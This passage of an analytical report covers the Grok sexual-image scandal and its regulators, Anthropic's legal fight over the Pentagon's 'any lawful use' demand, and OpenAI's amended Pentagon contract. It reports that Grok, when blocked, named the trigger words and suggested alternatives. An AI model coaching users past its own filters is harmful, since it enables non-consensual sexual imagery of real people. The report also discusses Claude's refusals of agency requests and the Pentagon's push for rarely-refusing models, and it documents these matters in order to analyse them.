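The blocks worked only partly. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people on request, even when the user said the subject hadn't consented. In November, Virginia's investigators opened a test account and again got Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised ones. They said that when a filter stopped a request, Grok identified the words that had triggered it and suggested alternatives.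 Virginia is suing the company, so it had a reason to look for failures, but Reuters had no such stake and had found much the same thing months earlier.

There is less evidence about the country-specific restrictions. Ofcom has described xAI's British restrictions and promised to monitor them, but its October update includes no test results. Some of the restrictions depend on a user's IP address, which people can disguise with a virtual private network.

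### xAI's safety staff

xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by The Washington Post and cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Virginia repeats the figure in its complaint, possibly from the same reporting, and adds that X laid off about half of its trust-and-safety engineers in November 2025, a month before the flood of images. The state also alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearing house between September and December, and that police initially couldn't use more than 90% of them because xAI had left out basic details about users and their locations. If so, xAI could detect abuse but had not done the routine work needed to make its reports useful.

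Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims in a lawsuit filed in California in June 2026 that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was failing to prioritise safety while developing Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a safety presentation, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If his account is accurate, xAI disregarded an internal warning roughly three months before Grok's editing tool caused the scandal.

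The most senior departure, that of co-founder Jimmy Ba, is harder to interpret. Ba led both research and safety, a combination that OpenAI adopted later in the year, and left in February 2026, a day after another co-founder, Tony Wu. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported that Ba publicly thanked Musk and said he would stay close "as a friend of the team". His exit is therefore not evidence of a dispute over safety.

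The harshest accounts are anonymous. Two former employees spoke to The Verge that month, at least one of whom had left before the latest departures. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." The other said Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship (Ha, 2026, *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*). *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* reported that one source attributed Grok's turn towards sexual content partly to xAI letting its safety team go, which left little review of its models.

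Musk gave a different reason for some of the departures, saying xAI had reorganised to "improve speed of execution" and had to part with some people, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. That doesn't answer the claim that he opposed restrictions, and other evidence is consistent with the anonymous accounts. Virginia alleges that in 2025 Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the limits on Grok Imagine, the image and video tool, and launched a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. The state also quotes xAI's own published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning someone was underage, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*.

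The company denies that it tolerated abuse. In November it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither this nor explicit images made without consent belonged on X or in Grok. It said it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against offenders' accounts and notifies the police. According to The Decoder's dates, X introduced its first restriction eight days after the surge in sexualised images began. None of the former employees' accounts describes safety staff delaying the feature or bringing about the later restrictions.

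### The cases in late 2026

Ofcom said on 14 October that it had gathered its evidence and was about to determine whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X did, it must issue a provisional view and let the company respond before making a final decision. The Commission's case was still unresolved in early December.

The British investigation had led to some changes by then. Ofcom found that accounts without age checks could still reach some pornography on X, and X fixed this. xAI stopped people with British IP addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornographic images in standalone Grok, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. These changes are stronger evidence of a regulator's influence than the January blocks, because xAI made them for British users after talks with Ofcom and well after the worldwide outcry.

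In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the AI subsidiary on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. The states argue that the companies deliberately used weak safeguards to win users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Virginia wants an injunction, repayment to consumers, the companies' profits from the conduct and up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. Before Virginia sued, the companies declined to sign an Assurance of Voluntary Compliance, a formal promise to obey the law.

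The EU has also changed its law. Since 2 December, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported. AFP described the ban as a consequence of the Grok case. The Commission is still consulting on guidelines for how the ban applies.

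So far, the orders have restricted a feature but have not visibly led the company to build a safety team. Most of them concern what Grok may produce, so a company can comply by adding a filter, blocking access in a country or withdrawing the tool. Ofcom's October account of the changes to standalone Grok lists only such restrictions and mentions no new staff or testing before launch. The staffing promises in the EU code don't address this either, because sexual images are not among the four risks that its signatories must assess.

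The duty to assess risks before launching a feature could have a more lasting effect, because companies need staff to do the assessment. X has published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, X will need people who can test Grok's features before release. xAI had two or three such people in 2025.

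## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms

British and EU regulators told xAI to restrict its model, whereas the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove restrictions. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the company had built a version for them called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department vetted the company for 18 months, then cleared it for top-secret work with those limits in place.

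### From the January memo to the ban

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its military and civilian staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

On 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, extended this demand to all AI suppliers. In a memo to the leaders of the Department of War (2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The memo also left less time for testing, because Hegseth wanted the latest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

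Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two red lines: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. The emails stayed polite, but the dispute became public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and newspapers reported on the talks.

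Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would cut the company off from the department and its partners and designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

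The day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He also pointed out that two of the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that its product was indispensable. He said Anthropic would help the department switch if it preferred another supplier.

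On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

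### What the designation barred

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, four days after announcing it, and based it on two statutes. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

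The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, as explained in Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. This difference in wording largely explains why two courts later reached opposite results.

Both designations were narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the department's letter covered only customers' use of Claude "as a direct part of" their contracts with the department. A defence contractor could therefore keep using Claude for its other business. Microsoft reached the same conclusion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). Palantir, another military contractor,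 had a harder problem because its Maven Smart System used Claude and the military was using Maven in its campaign against Iran.

The department's own instructions were broad too. On 5 March its chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, including those with no role in national security. Removing them was difficult because, until shortly before, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Bloomberg reported that the military was still using Claude in its Iran operations that week.

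Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services, also stopped using Claude, although section 3252 gives the Secretary of War no power over them. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

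### Who should set the limits

The government argued that elected leaders and the law decide what the military may do, and that a supplier has no authority to add its own rules. It also argued that commanders need to know a system will work when they depend on it. Michael made this case in a four-page memo of 2 March, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought someone had crossed a red line.

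Michael gave the court examples. He said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, it is the hardest part of Anthropic's position to defend, because an officer in combat can't wait for a company's permission. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

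Thayer (2026) defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argued that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on.

Anthropic had a different argument for each red line. It argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be essential to national defence. He said he had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, and that it had not accepted.

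Amodei based his argument about surveillance on civil liberties. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Amodei conceded that some of this is legal, but said that was only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

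The reliability argument is easier for a supplier to make. Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so it knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, and a manufacturer who says a product is unfit for some purpose isn't making military policy. The surveillance argument is more open to the government's objection, because Anthropic wanted a limit that Congress had not enacted. Still, a company can ordinarily decline to sell something for a use it thinks is wrong, and Amodei had offered to help the department leave. The government's case is a good reason to end the contract, but a much weaker reason to stop other agencies and private companies from dealing with Anthropic.

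Both sides also made the red lines sound stronger than they were. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the red lines were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means to enforce the policy, or to change or shut down a model once the department had it. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see them and the monitoring could not block anything. Anthropic therefore had no practical way to veto operations and little chance of finding out if the department broke the terms.

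### The California case

Anthropic sued on 9 March in San Francisco over the section 3252 designation and the wider ban, and in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit over the FASCSA designation.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the government's measures while the case continued. She called the designation "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", Semafor reported. Her order restored the situation that existed before 27 February but did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from lawfully moving to other suppliers.

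On 27 August, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. On its free speech claim, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive.

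Lin identified the government's motive from its own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without publicity, and that Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years without being punished. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years and praised its products.

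The government's other conduct undermined its claim to fear sabotage. On 4 March, two days after writing his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that is especially good at finding software vulnerabilities. Lin also noted that Michael wrote the memo, the only analysis behind the designation, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions.

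She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond before the ban, and that the designation violated section 3252. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quotes her as writing that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms. Anthropic lost one constitutional claim, that the president's order had violated the separation of powers.

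Lin issued a permanent injunction against the section 3252 designation and the agencies' related measures. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* later noted no further action in the case.

On 3 September, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). This did not contradict Lin's ruling, which had left the FASCSA designation in force.

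### The appeal in Washington

The Washington court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and they agreed to hear the case quickly. But they called that harm "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and weighed it against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) includes an extract from the order that describes Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation.

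The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, holding that FASCSA doesn't require malicious intent. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticises the ruling, explained that the majority relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges excused the lack of advance notice as a matter of urgency, noting that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. On free speech, they found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which they attributed to the failed negotiations.

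Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reported that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. Lin had interpreted what appear to be the same two incidents very differently. She found that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the first problem, which arose because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model. In the second, Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the use. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too.

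The two courts therefore disagree about why the government acted, and the facts give each some support. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic rejected a contract term. That fits the appeals court's view, although the essay and the press coverage had come earlier. The breadth of the original ban fits Lin's view better, because a failed negotiation over military software doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude.

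On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

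The department can still order its contractors to remove Claude from their work for it, though Mondaq noted that they need to act only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's record stock market listing, Michael told CNBC the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That is a longer list than the two uses in dispute in February. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said not for "war activities".

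### What changed in safety work

Anthropic kept both of the red lines that the ultimatum targeted, but it had made concessions in earlier negotiations. By January 2026 the department's version of the usage policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and Anthropic then agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. The talks ended without a contract, so it isn't clear how many of these later concessions took effect.

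There is no sign that Anthropic retrained Claude to satisfy the Pentagon, but the appeals court's reasoning could affect how other companies train their models. The majority concluded that Anthropic's training methods could constrain military operations even though the company had no access to the model afterwards. Safety staff use this kind of training to give a model values and teach it to refuse some requests, so a developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason to consider whether a safeguard could count against it.

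Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, made a similar point in support of a rehearing. They warned that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. These officials want the court to reverse itself, but their prediction is plausible because the majority counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic even after the company had dealt with them.

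The department has also reduced any single supplier's bargaining power, since it can turn to another company if one refuses a use in future. Michael said in May that the military had depended on one AI vendor and would "never again" do so, Washington Technology reported.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In the same week as the ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety commitment. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the dangers of its models, but version 3.0 removed this. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, competitors with weaker protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

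Little besides the timing suggests that Anthropic was trying to placate the Pentagon. The department wanted control over how it could use Claude. The scaling policy governs how Anthropic develops and releases its models, so dropping the pause gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. Heck's account of the 24 February meeting concerns surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Amodei's refusal two days later doesn't mention the scaling policy. A company would also be unlikely to draft such a large revision in the few days after an ultimatum.

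An indirect link is harder to rule out, because the dispute had been going on since autumn. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns illustrates the company's stated reason for changing the policy, which was that a developer that restricts itself alone can lose ground to competitors that don't. But Anthropic kept its red lines despite a direct government threat and gave up the pause without any known order to do so. On this evidence, competition explains the new policy better than the Pentagon's demand does.

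### The part played by safety staff

Anthropic's senior management handled the dispute. Amodei wrote the emails and the public refusal, and Heck joined him at the meeting with Hegseth. No safety committee review or staff vote appears in the court's account of the negotiations. This is consistent with the company's formal rules, which cover what a model can do rather than how customers use it.

Safety staff probably had some influence through their research. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", the kind of knowledge that testing produces. He did not say which tests showed that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons. It is also unknown who first proposed the red lines, or whether any employees argued for accepting the Pentagon's terms.

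The only internal document to become public is a message Amodei sent to employees within hours of the ban. He wrote that Anthropic had held its red lines "with integrity" and dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. The message is a chief executive's defence of a decision already made, so it reveals little about what his staff had advised.

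Technical expertise had a clearer effect in court. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work explained in sworn statements that a model does not change on its own after delivery and that Anthropic can't access it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company would have to train a replacement, which the department would test before using. The government offered no evidence against this and abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Lin relied on these statements in finding that the department had misunderstood the technology, and she cited an amicus brief from 38 employees of major AI companies on the risk to professional debate. In Washington, the same explanation was not enough, because the majority was concerned with what Anthropic could build into Claude before delivery.

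## OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon and its staff's response

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, but said it could uphold the same red lines by other means. On 27 February 2026, the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic's position. The deal revised a 2025 contract that OpenAI had valued at up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

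Procurement law didn't force OpenAI to accept this wording. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explained that a supplier may restrict how the government uses its product, and that the limits depend on the type of purchase and on what the two sides negotiate. OpenAI said it signed because the military needs strong models and because it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms and opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

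### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, listed three red lines: no use of the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. Anthropic had insisted on only the first two.

OpenAI said it would enforce these limits mainly through how it supplies the models. They run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack", the classifiers and other safeguards around a model, and can update it at any time. It also provides staff with security clearances, including engineers who help the government use the system and safety and alignment researchers who are "in the loop" and help to improve it. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the department breaks the terms.

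As written, this gives OpenAI more control than Anthropic had, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block anything. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, similarly argued that OpenAI's control of the cloud and the safeguards might restrict the military more than the contractual limits Anthropic had wanted (Tillipman, 2026).

The published clauses don't specify what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful request. The department could argue that it paid for all lawful uses, and OpenAI could argue that it controls the safeguards. Such a dispute became riskier for OpenAI in September, when the appeals court in Washington counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic. OpenAI also hasn't explained what it means for cleared researchers to be "in the loop". They might be able to read prompts and stop a use, or they might only advise on the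 next version of a classifier.

### What the clauses allow

The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". Most of the limits that follow refer to existing law or policy, so they are narrower than the red lines OpenAI announced.

OpenAI's red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that existing rules require a human to approve.

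OpenAI replied that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, which the contract doesn't provide. That is a good answer for drones, because an enemy may jam their connection. It doesn't address a cloud model that helps officers choose targets, but the red line doesn't prohibit that use as long as a person makes the decision.

The surveillance clause drew more criticism. The original version required the department to follow the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other rules when it handled private information for intelligence. It also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". In surveillance law, US persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents.

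Suppose a military analyst wants to know who attended a protest and where those people live. Tapping their phones would generally require a court order, so the contract would forbid using the model to analyse an illegal wiretap. But the analyst could buy phone location records from a data broker and ask the model to match them with browsing histories and home addresses. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said US law doesn't prohibit the government from buying such data or analysing it with AI, even when the result amounts to mass surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). A contract that permits everything lawful therefore permits this, unless another clause excludes it. The original clause covered only "private information", which arguably doesn't include records that anyone can buy.

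OpenAI said the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to carry it out. But that assurance depends on how the department defines surveillance. The journalist Mike Masnick pointed to Executive Order 12333, one of the authorities the contract cites, which lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad even when they also pick up Americans' messages.

Critics also disputed OpenAI's claim that the contract holds its models to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing, even if the government later relaxes them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), published by the research company Answer.AI, argued from 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful when the customer uses the product. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the same objection after OpenAI's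 head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said the company had intended the phrase to refer to the law at signing.

The published wording mostly supports the critics. It cites the Pentagon directive that requires testing of autonomous systems by its date, 25 January 2023, which supports OpenAI's reading for that directive. But it gives no date for the surveillance laws or for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must control a weapon, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy.

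### The amendment of 2 March

Altman asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI published two new clauses, which it added to the existing text.

| Subject | Published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
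| Purchased data | Not mentioned | The department "understands" the new limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Intelligence agencies | Must follow the cited laws and have a foreign intelligence purpose | OpenAI says the department affirmed that agencies such as the NSA will not use its services without a new agreement |
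| Autonomous weapons | Barred where existing rules require human control | No change |

The analyst's search for protesters would now break the contract, because it deliberately tracks Americans with purchased data. It is less clear whether the contract forbids searching for a foreign agent in a way that also processes millions of Americans' records, since the department could say that it never intended to monitor them. The second clause is also weaker than a plain prohibition, because it records what the department "understands".

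Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the change "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons, according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, objected to more than the wording, calling regulation by contract "profoundly inadequate" as a way to govern AI.

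Neither new clause includes the promise about intelligence agencies, which Mulligan said covers the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The promise rules out some of the most sensitive uses, but other parts of the military can also buy and analyse data about Americans, so the clause on purchased data still matters.

Nolan also cited a report in The Atlantic that Anthropic's request for similar guarantees on surveillance was a major reason its talks failed. If the report is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI at least some of what it had refused Anthropic a few days earlier. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The official may mean that the department gave up nothing it wanted, which would explain why it agreed so quickly.

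### What employees did

Employees had organised before OpenAI signed. An open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together". It urged them to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". It also criticised the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic.

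The Decoder reported an early count for the open letter of nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported a total of more than 200 on 27 February. A day later the count was 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), which said the organisers had confirmed that signatories were current employees, though some stayed publicly anonymous. By 10 March, Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900. Most signatures came from Google employees in the counts that list the companies separately, so the letter is weaker evidence of opinion inside OpenAI than its total suggests.

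The letter did not achieve its main aim at OpenAI, which signed a deal while people were still signing the letter. Some of the company's researchers then criticised the deal under their own names. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on X that he didn't think "this deal was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people viewed the post. Noam Brown, another researcher, said the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about legal forms of surveillance using AI. He thought the amendment addressed them, but added that the world shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies, TechRadar reported.

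Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, gave the deal qualified support in his blog post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), though he wrote that he would rather his company didn't work on weapons or spying at all. He thought critics paid too much attention to the contract's wording, and that the safeguards and monitoring OpenAI built would matter more. He argued that a safeguard can prevent mass surveillance without catching every misuse, because surveillance on that scale involves so many requests. This is plausible for a crude attempt, but a classifier may not be able to detect whether a file of location records came from a broker or a court order.

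Barak also wanted OpenAI to measure and report the risk of mass surveillance, as it does for biological weapons and cyber attacks. That would give safety staff a formal role in decisions about government use, which they largely lack under the company's rules.

At least one employee left over the deal, whom Fortune named as Caitlin Kalinowski, the former head of hardware and robotics rather than a member of the safety staff. Other staff stayed and asked for independent lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned colleagues. No such review has become public. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language after the amendment, a spokesperson sent only links to Altman's earlier statements.

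Altman took questions on X about the deal. On Monday he told employees in an internal post, which he then published, that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Mulligan answered some researchers' questions directly. Brown relayed her assurance that the contract didn't cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs much of what the NSA and CIA do.

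### Whether staff pressure changed the contract

Judging by the timing, criticism as a whole probably led to the amendment. On Saturday, OpenAI defended its original wording as stronger than that of any previous classified agreement, but by Monday it had asked the Pentagon for stronger wording. Axios attributed the change to a widespread backlash.

It is much harder to say how much of this was due to staff, because customers were leaving at the same time. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI amends Pentagon deal after backlash over surveillance concerns* (2026) reported rising uninstalls of ChatGPT. Users promoted a "delete ChatGPT" campaign, and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time. Lawyers and journalists also pointed out the gap on purchased data. The amendment closed part of that gap, but Jain had identified the gap as clearly as Brown had.

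Altman's internal post is the best evidence for staff influence, because it shows that he thought employees needed an explanation. Staff also had leverage that customers lacked, since researchers can take their skills to a competitor. However, the amendment left the weapons clause unchanged, although the open letter had called for limits on both surveillance and autonomous killing. Staff pressure probably contributed to the amendment, but OpenAI could have made it this quickly without that pressure.

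### The arrangement since March

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, predicted that a lack of transparency would make the effects of military AI hard to understand, and so far she has been right about this contract. Most of the new evidence comes from a freedom-of-information lawsuit by The Intercept, which is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described a contract amendment dated 27 February that provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, which run operations, and in other "warfighting support settings". The amendment describes them as helping government employees use the system, which is a different job from checking whether those employees cross a red line. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which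 might explain what the cleared safety researchers can do.

In another document, the Pentagon described "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards.

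OpenAI said that the document was a draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the department had agreed to remove it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew that statement within hours, and later said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson then said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. If the company rejected this request, it kept its public promise not to remove key safeguards for national security work. The 27 February contract has a section under the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted its text, so outsiders can't check what replaced the phrase.

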